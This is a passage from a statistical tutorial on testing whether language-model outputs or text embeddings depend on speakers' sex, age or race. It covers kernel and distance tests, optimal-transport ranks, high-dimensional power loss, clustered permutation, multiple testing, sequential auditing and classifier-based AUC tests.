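Age has no two groups to compare. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) handles this case by adding a second kernel, l(a, a′), for the similarity of two speakers' attributes. Let (X, A), (X′, A′) and (X″, A″) be three independently drawn summaries with their speakers' attributes. Then

HSIC = E[k(X, X′) l(A, A′)] + E[k(X, X′)] E[l(A, A′)] − 2 E[k(X, X′) l(A, A″)].

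The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the joint distribution of X and A and the distribution they would have if they were independent. To estimate it, the auditor makes one table of similarities between all pairs of embeddings and another for all pairs of attributes. The auditor then centres each table by subtracting the row and column averages from every entry and adding the overall average. HSIC is the average product of matching entries in the two centred tables. It is large when speakers of similar age have similar summaries.

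Distance covariance follows the same recipe with tables of distances. If dᵢⱼ is the centred distance between embeddings i and j, and eᵢⱼ the centred distance between the speakers' attributes, its square is

dCov² = (1/n²) Σ dᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ,

with the sum over all pairs.

Statisticians developed the distance versions and machine-learning researchers the kernel versions, and for some years the connection was unclear. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that the distance versions are special cases. Choose any fixed point x₀ and define the kernel

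k(x, x′) = ½(‖x − x₀‖ + ‖x′ − x₀‖ − ‖x − x′‖).

With this kernel, the energy distance equals 2 MMD². If the attribute also has a kernel of the same kind, dCov² equals 4 HSIC.

When A is a label for two groups, the tests of independence also reduce to comparisons of two samples. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018) shows by rearranging sums that HSIC is then a constant times MMD². If l is 1 for two speakers of the same sex and 0 otherwise, and the MMD averages include each text's similarity to itself, the relation is

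HSIC = 2(n₁n₀)²/n⁴ × MMD².

The same constant links dCov² to the energy distance when the labels are 0 and 1. The constant depends only on the group sizes, which shuffling the labels doesn't change, so the permutation p-values are identical. For two groups, HSIC and MMD with the same kernel are therefore the same permutation test, and reporting both adds no evidence.

With three or more groups, distance covariance and the energy statistic are equivalent when all the groups have the same size, according to *Universally Consistent K-Sample Tests via Dependence Measures* (2019). Otherwise they can weight pairs of groups differently, so the two tests could give different but equally valid p-values for the four combinations of sex and race in the previous section.

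### Which kernels detect every difference

A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Feature Selection for Discovering Distributional Treatment Effect Modifiers* (2022) explains that, roughly, a characteristic kernel compares all the moments of the distributions, which are their averages, variances and higher-order counterparts. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) lists the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels as characteristic. The linear kernel, the dot product of two vectors, compares only averages, and a quadratic kernel compares only averages, variances and covariances.

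Suppose every summary of a woman's speech has a warmth score of 0.5, while half of the men's summaries score 0 and half score 1. Both averages are 0.5, so the MMD with a linear kernel is zero. The energy distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the auditor squared the distances first, the result would be 2 × 0.25 − 0 − 0.5 = 0, because squared distance corresponds to the linear kernel. Cosine similarity, a popular measure for embeddings, is a linear kernel on vectors scaled to length 1, so an MMD based on it also detects only a difference between the average scaled vectors.

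Energy distance and distance covariance with ordinary distances detect every kind of dependence, provided the relevant averages are finite. HSIC also detects every kind if the kernels for both X and A are characteristic. The same-sex kernel is characteristic.

These guarantees assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, the test's power depends on how well the kernel suits the difference between the distributions. In simulations by Sejdinovic and colleagues, a Gaussian kernel and ordinary distance did about equally well when two distributions had different means in one coordinate. When the variance of one coordinate differed, the Gaussian kernel did much better, but its advantage shrank as dimensions were added, until both did poorly. For a fine ripple in an otherwise normal distribution, raising distances to the power 1/3 gave almost error-free results even where the other two did poorly.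 Small powers and bandwidths make the test more sensitive to fine detail, while large ones make it more sensitive to broad shifts. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) examines the loss of power in high dimensions, which the next section discusses.

A common default sets the bandwidth h to the median distance between all pairs of texts in the pooled sample. The test remains valid because shuffling the labels leaves this median unchanged. Trying ten bandwidths and reporting the smallest p-value makes the test invalid. An auditor who chooses the bandwidth by its results has to repeat the whole search within each shuffle, as part of computing the test statistic.

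### Ranks in one dimension and in many

The Wilcoxon rank-sum test replaces scores with their ranks, so its threshold can be known in advance, whereas a permutation test on the raw scores must recompute the threshold for each dataset. If the auditor ranks the eight warmth scores together from 1 to 8, the women's summaries hold ranks 8, 7, 6 and 4, which add up to 25. Under the null hypothesis, all 70 sets of four ranks are equally likely, and two of them add up to 25 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, as before. These probabilities are the same for every continuous score on any eight texts, so a printed table can replace the shuffling. The test also resists outliers, since changing 0.9 to 900 does not change the ranks.

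Vectors have no natural order, and ranking each coordinate separately doesn't make a test distribution-free, because the joint pattern of ranks still depends on how the coordinates are correlated. Hallin and coauthors found a solution in optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. *Multivariate Rank-based Distribution-free Nonparametric Testing using Measure Transportation* (Deb and Sen, 2019) explains the idea by describing ordinary ranks as the solution to an assignment problem. Each observation is matched to a different one of the points 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 so that the sum of squared distances is as small as possible, which gives the smallest observation 1/n, the next 2/n, and so on.

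The same problem makes sense in any number of dimensions. Fix a grid of n points c₁, …, cₙ spread evenly over a cube, and choose the permutation σ that minimises

Σ ‖xᵢ − c_σ(i)‖².

The multivariate rank of xᵢ is the grid point assigned to it. Suppose there are four embeddings, (0.1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.9), (0.8, 0.4) and (5, 7), and the grid points are (¼, ¼), (¼, ¾), (¾, ¼) and (¾, ¾). The best assignment matches them in that order. The outlier (5, 7) gets the grid point (¾, ¾), and would get the same point if it were ten times as far away.

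*Distribution-free tests of multivariate independence* (Shi, Drton and colleagues, 2021) uses a grid in a ball instead of a cube. For 200 summaries, the grid could combine 20 directions with 10 distances from the centre. The assigned point's distance from the centre serves as the rank, and its direction serves as a multivariate version of a plus or minus sign. The paper cites a comparison by Hallin and Mordant in which the choice between cube and ball made only a modest difference.

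If the pooled embeddings are independent draws from one continuous distribution, every matching of embeddings to grid points is equally likely. The grid points matched to women's summaries are then a random subset of the grid, whatever the distribution of the embeddings. Any statistic computed from the ranks and labels therefore has a null distribution that depends only on the grid and the group sizes. Deb and Sen compute the energy distance between the two groups' grid points. *Pitman Efficiency Lower Bounds for Multivariate Distribution-Free Tests Based on Optimal Transport* (Deb, Bhattacharya and Sen, 2021) does the same with the MMD and with the distance between the groups' average ranks. As the sample grows, the rank versions of energy distance and MMD eventually detect any difference between continuous distributions, but comparing average ranks can miss some.

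Replacing data with ranks discards information, but the resulting test may need few extra observations. Deb and colleagues compared their test of average ranks with Hotelling's T², the standard test for a difference between average vectors. When the groups differ only by a shift and the coordinates are independent, Hotelling's test needs at least 86 observations for every 100 that the rank test needs. With a grid modelled on the normal distribution, the rank test needs no more observations than Hotelling's. With heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are common, it can need far fewer. These results apply when the number of dimensions is fixed and the sample grows, which is very different from an audit with 200 summaries and 1,024 dimensions. However, Deb and colleagues found their tests competitive in high-dimensional simulations.

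### Group labels and duplicate texts

Deb and Sen, and Shi and colleagues, also developed tests of independence that rank X and A separately. These tests suit an attribute such as exact age but not sex, because the theory requires both variables to have continuous distributions. If A takes only two values, a hundred women are all tied, so their assignment to a hundred different grid points is arbitrary. Group labels need the two-sample version, which ranks the pooled embeddings once and doesn't rank the labels.

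The embeddings must still have a continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Text embeddings never strictly meet this condition, because a model can write only countably many texts, but in practice the concern is whether ties occur in the sample. Language models often produce duplicates, especially when the answers are short or contain stock phrases, and identical texts have identical embeddings. Swapping the grid points assigned to two identical embeddings gives an equally good assignment, so the best assignment is no longer unique.

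Breaking ties by row order can cause a false alarm. Suppose a model returns the same sentence for all eight speeches, and the data file lists the women first. The women then get ranks 1 to 4 and the men get ranks 5 to 8, so a two-sided rank test gives p = 2/70 even though the outputs are identical. Randomizing the row order before assigning ranks restores the guarantee, because the tie-breaking no longer depends on sex, but it also makes the result depend partly on chance. A permutation test on the embeddings doesn't need this step, because every shuffle gives the same statistic and so p = 1.

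### Three guarantees with one name

Researchers call all these tests "nonparametric", and some use "distribution-free" for more than one kind of guarantee. An auditor should check which guarantee a test has.

Permutation tests keep the type I error rate at or below α for every sample size and every distribution, given exchangeability. The auditor has to shuffle the data because the statistic's null distribution differs between datasets. Rank tests have the same guarantee, and their null distribution is known in advance. Papers on optimal transport usually reserve "distribution-free" for this stronger property. *Distribution-Free Joint Independence Testing and Robust Independent Component Analysis Using Optimal Transport* (Niu and Bhattacharya, 2022) uses it to simulate the threshold of a rank test without any data.

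Asymptotic tests guarantee only that the error rate approaches α as the sample grows. For the MMD, the usual test relies on a limiting distribution that is a weighted sum of squared normal variables. The weights depend on the unknown distribution of the embeddings, so the auditor has to estimate them. In simulations by Sejdinovic and colleagues with distance kernels, estimating the weights gave error rates between 4.7% and 5.1% at the 5% level. A cruder method, which replaces the weights with a general upper bound, gave rates below 1% and had much less power.

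Shi and colleagues stress a weakness of asymptotic guarantees. A test's type I error rate may approach α for each distribution, but more slowly for some than for others, so at any given sample size it may still be far too high for some distributions. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of summaries for both sexes, and the auditor has 10 summaries of women's speeches and 1,000 of men's. A standard z-test for the difference between two proportions rejects almost every time at least one of the women's summaries contains the phrase, so its type I error rate is about 9% at the 5% level.

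| | Permutation test | Optimal-transport rank test | Asymptotic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I error rate | At most α for any sample size | At most α for any sample size | Approaches α as the sample grows |
| Source of the threshold | Shuffles of the auditor's data | Calculation or simulation before the data arrive | A limiting distribution, often with estimated weights |
| Effect of duplicate texts | Remains valid | Needs random tie-breaking | Depends on the test |

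### Computing costs

For the kernel and distance statistics, the auditor first computes a table of n² similarities or distances. With 10,000 summaries, the table has 100 million entries and takes up about 800 megabytes at double precision. For each shuffle, the auditor only has to add up the stored entries in a new arrangement, so B shuffles take about B × n² steps. With 999 shuffles, that is about 100 billion additions, which an ordinary computer can manage.

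Optimal-transport ranks require no shuffling of the data, but finding the best assignment can take on the order of n³ steps. Ignoring constant factors, this is more computation than the shuffles need once n is larger than B. For 10,000 summaries it is about a trillion steps, although faster approximate methods exist. Rank tests save the most computation when an auditor examines many models on samples of the same size, because the auditor can use one simulated null distribution for all of them, though each new set of embeddings still needs its own assignment.

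For larger collections, *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) combines shuffling with the Nyström method, which approximates the full table using each text's similarities to a small set of reference texts. If the auditor chooses the reference texts without looking at the labels, the permutation test remains valid, because the proof of its validity holds for any statistic. Asymptotic tests avoid the shuffles but give up the exact guarantee. An auditor short of computing time can keep that guarantee by using fewer shuffles, since a permutation test with 99 shuffles is as valid as one with 9,999 and only somewhat less powerful.

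## Dimension, repeated prompts and other threats to these tests

High-dimensional embeddings reduce a permutation test's power, sometimes so much that a failure to reject means very little, but the test remains valid. Asymptotic tests can lose validity as well as power. In *A Martingale Kernel Independence Test* (2026), an HSIC test that avoids shuffling had an inflated type I error rate with 100 observations in 500 dimensions. Repeated names, prompts or speakers break exchangeability, which can make even permutation tests invalid.

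### How 768 coordinates hide a difference

Suppose an embedding has 768 independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution. The difference between two texts in one coordinate has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Over all 768 coordinates, the squared distance between two texts averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of √(768 × 8), or about 78. If women's summaries average 0.5 higher in one coordinate, the mean squared distance between a woman's summary and a man's rises by 0.5² = 0.25. That is 0.3% of a standard deviation, compared with 9% in an embedding with only that coordinate.

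Averaging over many pairs of texts helps, but not enough. With 100 summaries for each sex, a z-test on the shifted coordinate alone has about 94% power at the 5% level. A test based on the distance between the two average embeddings has about 10% power, because it adds the noise from 767 coordinates that don't differ. To reach 94% with that test, the auditor would need about 1,100 summaries for each sex.

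*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* found the same decline for MMD and for distance correlation, a rescaled distance covariance. Many researchers had believed otherwise, partly because the error in estimating the MMD does not grow with dimension. The tests lose power because the MMD itself shrinks faster than the sampling noise. With a Gaussian kernel and the median bandwidth, the shift of 0.5 gives a squared MMD of about 0.05 in one dimension and 0.0001 in 768. The squared MMD in this example falls in inverse proportion to the dimension, whereas the noise falls roughly in inverse proportion to its square root, according to *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022).

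Some earlier simulations had also made the task easier as dimensions were added, by shifting every new coordinate. *On the Decreasing Power* instead holds constant the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily an ideal test could tell two distributions apart. A fixed shift in one coordinate keeps this divergence the same, and with such a shift the power of the MMD test fell at every bandwidth tried as dimensions were added. The median bandwidth worked best for normal distributions, but much larger bandwidths did better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails.

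### Why kernels start to compare only averages

In the example, about 95% of squared distances lie between 1,380 and 1,690. Over that range, a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth falls only from about 0.64 to 0.58, almost in a straight line. A kernel that is linear in the squared distance compares only averages, so the Gaussian kernel, though characteristic, loses much of its ability to detect other differences.

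Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, proved a version of this for independence tests. When X and A are both long vectors whose coordinates are not too strongly dependent, and the sample is small relative to their length,

dCov² ≈ (1/τ) Σᵢ Σⱼ cov²(Xᵢ, Aⱼ),

where τ is a scaling constant. HSIC has the same form with a different constant. Covariance measures only linear dependence, so both tests have almost no power when every coordinate of X is related to A but uncorrelated with it.

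A sex label is a single variable rather than a long vector, so the auditor needs the two-group version of the result. Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, studied permutation tests with the energy distance and the MMD. These tests mainly detect differences in the coordinates' means and in their total variance. Suppose women's and men's summaries have the same means, but women's have higher variance in half of the coordinates and lower variance in the other half, by the same amount. The total variance is then equal, and the tests can miss the difference even though it affects every coordinate.

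A larger sample restores some of the lost sensitivity. Yan and Zhang show that if the sample grows more slowly than the square root of the dimension p, the MMD detects only differences in means and total variance. If it grows faster than √p but more slowly than p^(3/2), the MMD can also detect large enough differences in covariances. Differences confined to skewness or other higher moments require a sample that grows at least as fast as p^(3/2). For 768 coordinates, √p is about 28 and p^(3/2) is about 21,000. These are growth rates rather than cut-offs, but they suggest that an audit of 2,000 summaries could easily miss a difference confined to higher moments.

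### Real embeddings vary in few directions

All these results assume that variation is spread over many directions, but in real embeddings it is not. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded 10,000 Wikipedia passages with several models. They estimated the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface the vectors lie near. For one model whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, the estimate was between 13 and 51, depending on the instruction given to the model. They also scored how evenly the variance was spread, from 0 (concentrated) to 1 (equal in all directions). Embedders built on large language models mostly scored below 0.1.

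Concentrating the variance in a few directions makes the test better at finding differences along those directions and worse at finding them elsewhere. If the total variance stays at 768 but nearly all of it is spread equally over 20 directions, the squared distance still averages 1,536, but its standard deviation rises from 78 to about 486. Distances then differ enough for the kernel's curvature to matter, so the test can again detect differences in shape. If the sexes differ by half a standard deviation along one of the 20 directions, the mean squared distance rises by 9.6, or 2% of its standard deviation. A shift of 0.5 in one of the other directions still adds only 0.25, which is now 0.05% of the standard deviation. In an embedding that mostly encodes topic, a speaker's sex may well lie along one of these minor directions.

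*Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (Cheng and Xie, 2021) proves that when vectors lie on or very near a low-dimensional curved surface, the test's power depends on the surface's dimension, not the number of coordinates. In its experiments with handwritten digits, bandwidths far below the median worked better. The paper's guarantee can still require a lot of data. On a 20-dimensional surface with smooth distributions, halving the paper's measure of the difference between the groups multiplies the sample size in the guarantee by 2⁷ = 128.

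### Recovering power

Changing the distance can help. Zhu and Shao recommend the sum of absolute coordinate differences, which can detect differences in the coordinates' individual distributions when enough coordinates differ. Zhu and colleagues compute a distance covariance for each pair of coordinates and add the results. Both methods miss differences that appear only in combinations of coordinates, such as the "exclusive or" of two features. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) proposes metrics that compare small groups of coordinates, which can detect some of these differences.

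The auditor can also project the embeddings onto fewer directions before testing. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, are a common choice. As with the median bandwidth, the test remains valid if the auditor computes them from the pooled embeddings without using the labels. Projection removes noise, but it also removes any group difference that lies outside the chosen directions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that, for some embedders, classifying texts with only the first 8 coordinates worked almost as well as using all of them. Their tasks included sentiment and toxicity, so 8 coordinates may not preserve information about sex.

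Aggregated tests combine several kernels, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the right one. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) uses two such tests, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, as benchmarks. MMDAgg tries many kernels and bandwidths and sets their thresholds jointly, so that the chance of any false alarm stays at α. MMD-FUSE merges the kernels' results into one statistic and compares it with the values it takes on shuffled data.

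Adding kernels does not always increase a test's power. *DUAL* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared a set of 20 kernels with random subsets of five, and some of the subsets did better. Using two strong kernels that respond to the same features adds little over using one, and adding a weak kernel to a strong one can make the test worse. The paper's method uses half the data to learn kernels that are powerful and different from each other, then runs the test on the other half.

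An auditor can check any method's power by planting a known difference in the data. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) did this in an audit of simulated hiring, lending and medical triage, and the measured disparities tracked the sizes of the planted ones. The audit found no demographic differences, and this check makes that result more informative.

### Two thousand responses worth three hundred

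Suppose an auditor gives a model 100 names, 50 female and 50 male, and collects 20 responses for each. Responses to one name tend to resemble each other, perhaps because the model associates that name with a certain age or social class. Let ρ be the share of the variance within each sex that lies between names. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of an average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives Kish's formula from 1965 for clusters of m observations:

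design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 2,000 responses are equivalent to 2,000/6.7, or about 300, independent ones. An auditor who ignores this underestimates the standard error by a factor of 2.6, and a z-test at the nominal 5% level then gives a false positive about 45% of the time. A permutation test that shuffles all 2,000 labels separately has the same problem.

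Collecting more responses per name hardly helps. With 200 for each of 100 names, the 20,000 responses are equivalent to about 330 independent ones, and adding more per name cannot raise that figure above 100/0.3 ≈ 333. Two responses for each of 1,000 names would be equivalent to about 1,540. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of automated peer review, collected 80,000 responses per prompt from 40 author names. Even if names accounted for only 1% of the variance, those responses would be equivalent to about 3,800 independent ones in a comparison between groups of names.

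The auditor should calculate ρ separately within each group, since a real difference between the sexes would otherwise count as variation between names. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, found a design effect of 3.83 within groups and 5.35 on the pooled data. For a single score, such as warmth, auditors can also use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for groups of related test questions. Each coordinate of an embedding can have its own ρ, so for embeddings it is simpler to change how the labels are shuffled.

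### Shuffling at the right level

*Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) gives the general rule. If the attribute varies within a cluster, the auditor shuffles labels only within clusters. If every member of a cluster has the same label, the auditor shuffles labels among whole clusters.

| Design | Permitted shuffle |
|---|---|
| Each name indicates one sex and has 20 responses | Sex labels among names, with all 20 responses moving together |
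| Each prompt appears in a male and a female version | Sex labels within each prompt |
| Each speaker has given several speeches | Sex labels among speakers, with each speaker's speeches moving together |

*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) explains that the auditor doesn't need to know how strongly the observations within a block depend on each other. But whole blocks are interchangeable only if they have the same size and the same internal pattern of dependence. Collecting the same number of responses for every name satisfies the first requirement. In the parliamentary example, where some members speak far more often than others, the auditor can draw the same number of speeches from each member.

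*Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020) reports a simulation in which standard tests that ignored clusters rejected a true null hypothesis 9% to 14% of the time at the 5% level. Permutations that respected the clusters brought the rates much closer to 5%. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) argues that an adjustment is needed only when the researcher samples whole clusters or assigns the attribute to whole clusters. When both cues appear in every prompt, shuffling within prompts can increase power, because it removes the differences between prompts from the comparison.

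The restricted shuffle also shows that a few names provide little evidence. With four female and four male names, the smallest possible p-value is no lower than it was for the eight summaries in the previous section, even if each name has a thousand responses.

Many audits combine every name with every prompt, so each response shares its name with some responses and its prompt with others. If no combination is missing, every name has the same prompts, and the auditor can treat all the responses to one name as a block and shuffle the sex labels among the names. For regressions that also adjust for other variables, Guo, Toulis and Wang (2026), in *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering*, permute names and prompts together. Their test is valid in samples of any size if the regression errors are exchangeable across both names and prompts, but it applies to a numerical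 score rather than a whole embedding.

### Choosing after seeing the results

An auditor who tries three kernels on each of a model's 32 layers runs 96 tests. If the tests were independent and the embeddings did not depend on sex, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.05 or less would be 1 − 0.95⁹⁶, or over 99%. Neighbouring layers have similar embeddings, so the true chance is lower, but reporting only the layer with the smallest p-value still makes the test invalid. The same applies to trying several embedders.

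The simplest remedy is to fix the embedder, layer and kernel in advance. If the auditor doesn't know which to choose, they can use part of the data to choose and the rest to test, as Zhou and colleagues do. All the responses to one name need to stay in the same part, because otherwise the auditor may pick a layer that reflects peculiarities of certain names and then find them again in the test data. Splitting reduces power, since fewer names remain for the test. Repeating the whole search within each shuffle uses all the data and accounts for the similarity between layers, but requires more computation.

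An auditor who wants to report every test has to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing α by that number. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, so their threshold would be 0.05/36 ≈ 0.0014. If there were no real differences, we would still expect about two of the 36 p-values to fall below 0.05 by chance. None of their results were significant after correction. A permutation test needs at least 719 shuffles to reach the Bonferroni threshold, so with 99 shuffles no result could be significant.

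Like Bonferroni, Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm, and it is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with α/36, the next with α/35, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method may be more suitable for an exploratory search over hundreds of features. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the rejections, which lets it find more real differences, but it requires the tests to be independent or to have a certain kind of positive dependence.

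### Watching a deployed system

Regulators and companies may want to monitor a system continuously. If an auditor repeats a test at the 5% level ten times as data accumulate at a steady rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) offers a test whose results the auditor can check at any time without this increase in false alarms.

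The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the system's fairness. Suppose a system decides in each round whether to offer a home visit to one woman and one man, drawn at random. Before seeing the decisions, the auditor chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1. The wealth is then multiplied by

1 + λ(Ŷ_woman − Ŷ_man),

where Ŷ is 1 for an offer and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.4, wealth grows by 40% if only the woman gets an offer, falls by 40% if only the man does, and otherwise stays the same. If the system offers visits to both sexes at the same rate, the expected multiplier is 1 whatever the stake. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to 1/20. The auditor can therefore reject fairness as soon as it does, with a type I error rate of at most 5%. If the system made offers to 60% of women and 40% of men, this would typically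 take about 80 rounds.

For embeddings, the auditor replaces Ŷ with a function of the embedding that takes values between 0 and 1, and can refit it after every round to separate the sexes better. The guarantee holds as long as the auditor fixes the function and the stake before seeing the next pair. Repeated names are a problem here too, because an auditor who has already seen how the model treats a name can bet on that name's peculiarities. Each round should therefore use new names.

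*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses likelihoods instead of bets to test whether a classifier's disparity is within a set tolerance, with as few queries as possible. If the classifier's scores are available, the auditor can use them as well as its decisions, but a test on scores only approximates a test of the decisions.

### Errors in the group labels

Auditors often have to infer sex or race from names, photographs or other records. Suppose a share a of the people labelled women are men, and a share b of those labelled men are women. If the errors are unrelated to the texts among people of the same sex, then

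P(X | labelled woman) − P(X | labelled man) = (1 − a − b) [P(X | woman) − P(X | man)].

If the true groups don't differ, the labelled groups don't either, so the test remains valid, but it loses power. With a = b = 0.1, every difference shrinks to 80% of its true size and the squared MMD to 64%, so the auditor needs about 1.6 times as many texts.

Errors in the protected attribute labels can cause false alarms if they are related to the text. For example, an auditor might use a classifier to infer each writer's sex from an unsigned summary. If the classifier tends to guess "woman" for summaries about health, the text will depend on the label even if it is independent of the writer's actual sex. Inferring race from postcodes carries a similar risk when the texts mention housing or income.

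Asking a language model to label the same person several times may not remove the errors, because the model tends to repeat them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to such repeated judgments. Ten judgments with a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent ones. Comparing a random sample of labels with people's self-descriptions is more useful because it lets the auditor estimate a and b. If both are 0.1 and the errors are unrelated to the decisions, an observed demographic parity gap of 8 points corresponds to a true gap of about 10.

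## Predicting the attribute from embeddings or text

With kernel and distance tests, the auditor must choose in advance how to measure the similarity of two texts. A classifier can instead learn from the data which features separate the groups. If it predicts speakers' sex better than chance from summaries it was not trained on, the summaries depend on sex.

### Accuracy on unseen texts

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the test for two groups of equal size:

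1. Pair each embedding with its group label.
2. Shuffle the pairs and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label from the embedding.
4. Compute its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing would give.

If X ⫫ A, the classifier has a 50% chance of being right about each test text, so the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. With 100 test texts, the probability of 59 or more correct answers is 4.4%, so 59 is enough to reject independence at the 5% level. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) notes that such tests are valid for any classifier, though a bad one lowers the power. When texts share a name or speaker, they still have to stay together, so a permutation test by name or speaker replaces the binomial distribution.

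Accuracy on the training texts can't replace accuracy on held-out texts, because with 200 summaries and 1,024 coordinates, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels perfectly, real or shuffled. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) shows that the power of a permutation test based on training accuracy therefore falls to zero as the dimension grows. Small test sets also reduce power, because accuracy can take only a few values. With 20 test texts, the classifier needs 15 correct answers to be significant at the 5% level, and the actual type I error rate is only 2.1%.

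Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and there are m test texts. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate power at the 5% level as

Φ[(ε√m − 1.645/2) / √(¼ − ε²)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a true accuracy of 55%, the power is 26% with 100 test texts and 94% with 1,000. Moving texts from the test part to the training part may raise ε but lowers m. Simple classifiers need less training data, which leaves more texts for the test, but they miss complicated patterns.

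Learning a classifier is harder than detecting a difference, so testing for a difference by training a classifier loses power. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, calculated the power for a linear classifier and two normal distributions that differ only in their means. It depends on the sample size and dimension in the same way as for the best possible test, apart from a constant factor. For small differences in many dimensions, their formulas imply that the classifier needs about 2.5 times as many texts for the same power. In the earlier example of a shift in one of 768 coordinates, with 100 summaries for each sex, its power would be about 6%, compared with 10% for the test based on average embeddings.

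A flexible classifier can make up for this when the difference is not a simple shift. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small neural network to tell apart machine-learning papers on different topics, such as Bayesian methods and deep learning. With 138 to 394 test examples, it detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of topics. A test with the full MMD statistic detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair.

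### Ranking instead of guessing

Accuracy can fail to reveal dependence when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose 100 summaries come from women and 900 from men, and a certain phrase appears in 30 of the women's and 90 of the men's. Three-quarters of the summaries with the phrase are still men's, so the most accurate rule is to answer "man" every time. That rule is 90% accurate, as it would be if the phrase were unrelated to sex.

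*On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* suggests changing the cutoff. Here the auditor could label a summary as a woman's when the estimated probability exceeds 10%, the share of women in the training data. The estimate is 25% for summaries with the phrase and 8% for those without it, so the classifier now correctly labels 30% of women's summaries and 90% of men's, for a balanced accuracy of 60%. The test remains valid as long as the auditor sets the cutoff without using the test texts.

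The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids cutoffs altogether. The curve plots the share of women's texts that score above a cutoff against the share of men's texts that do, for every possible cutoff. If s(x) is the classifier's score for how likely a text is to be a woman's, and F and M are randomly chosen texts by a woman and a man, then

AUC = P(s(F) > s(M)) + ½ P(s(F) = s(M)).

A score unrelated to sex gives an AUC of 0.5, however unequal the groups are in size. If we treat the eight warmth scores from the earlier example as a classifier's output, the woman's text scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs of one woman's and one man's text, so the AUC is 0.94. Mougan and colleagues compared the AUC and accuracy versions of the test on simulated data with logistic regression, and the AUC version had more power.

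### Brunner-Munzel or Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney

The AUC is a rescaled rank sum, so the traditional way to check whether it differs from 0.5 is the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, or Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test. But this test calculates the sampling error as if the scores had the same distribution in both groups. In the earlier example, where every woman's summary scores 0.5 for warmth and the men's score 0 or 1 equally often, the AUC is exactly 0.5. Yet with equal groups of any large size, the test rejects about 14% of the time, according to an analysis in *Detection coherence of tests* (2026). That is too many false alarms for a test of whether the AUC is 0.5. It also means that the test misses an obvious difference between the two distributions about 86% of the time. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that textbooks are therefore wrong to present it as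 a test of equal distributions.

The Brunner-Munzel test estimates the error separately for each group:

T = (AUC − ½) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀).

For each of the n₁ women's texts, the auditor computes the share of men's texts that it outscores; s₁² is the variance of these shares. Likewise, s₀² is the variance, across the n₀ men's texts, of the share of women's texts that outscore each one. A t distribution then gives the p-value. *Analyzing lognormal data* reports simulations in which unequal spreads inflated the Mann-Whitney test's type I error rate, while the Brunner-Munzel test's rate stayed near 5% with at least about ten observations per group.

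If X ⫫ A, an already trained classifier's scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the Mann-Whitney test is valid for the null hypothesis of independence. Mougan and colleagues recommend the Brunner-Munzel test instead because it doesn't assume that the two groups' score distributions have the same shape. A Brunner-Munzel rejection therefore supports a more specific claim, that the classifier tends to rank one group's texts above the other's, and the test also gives a confidence interval for the AUC that allows for unequal spreads.

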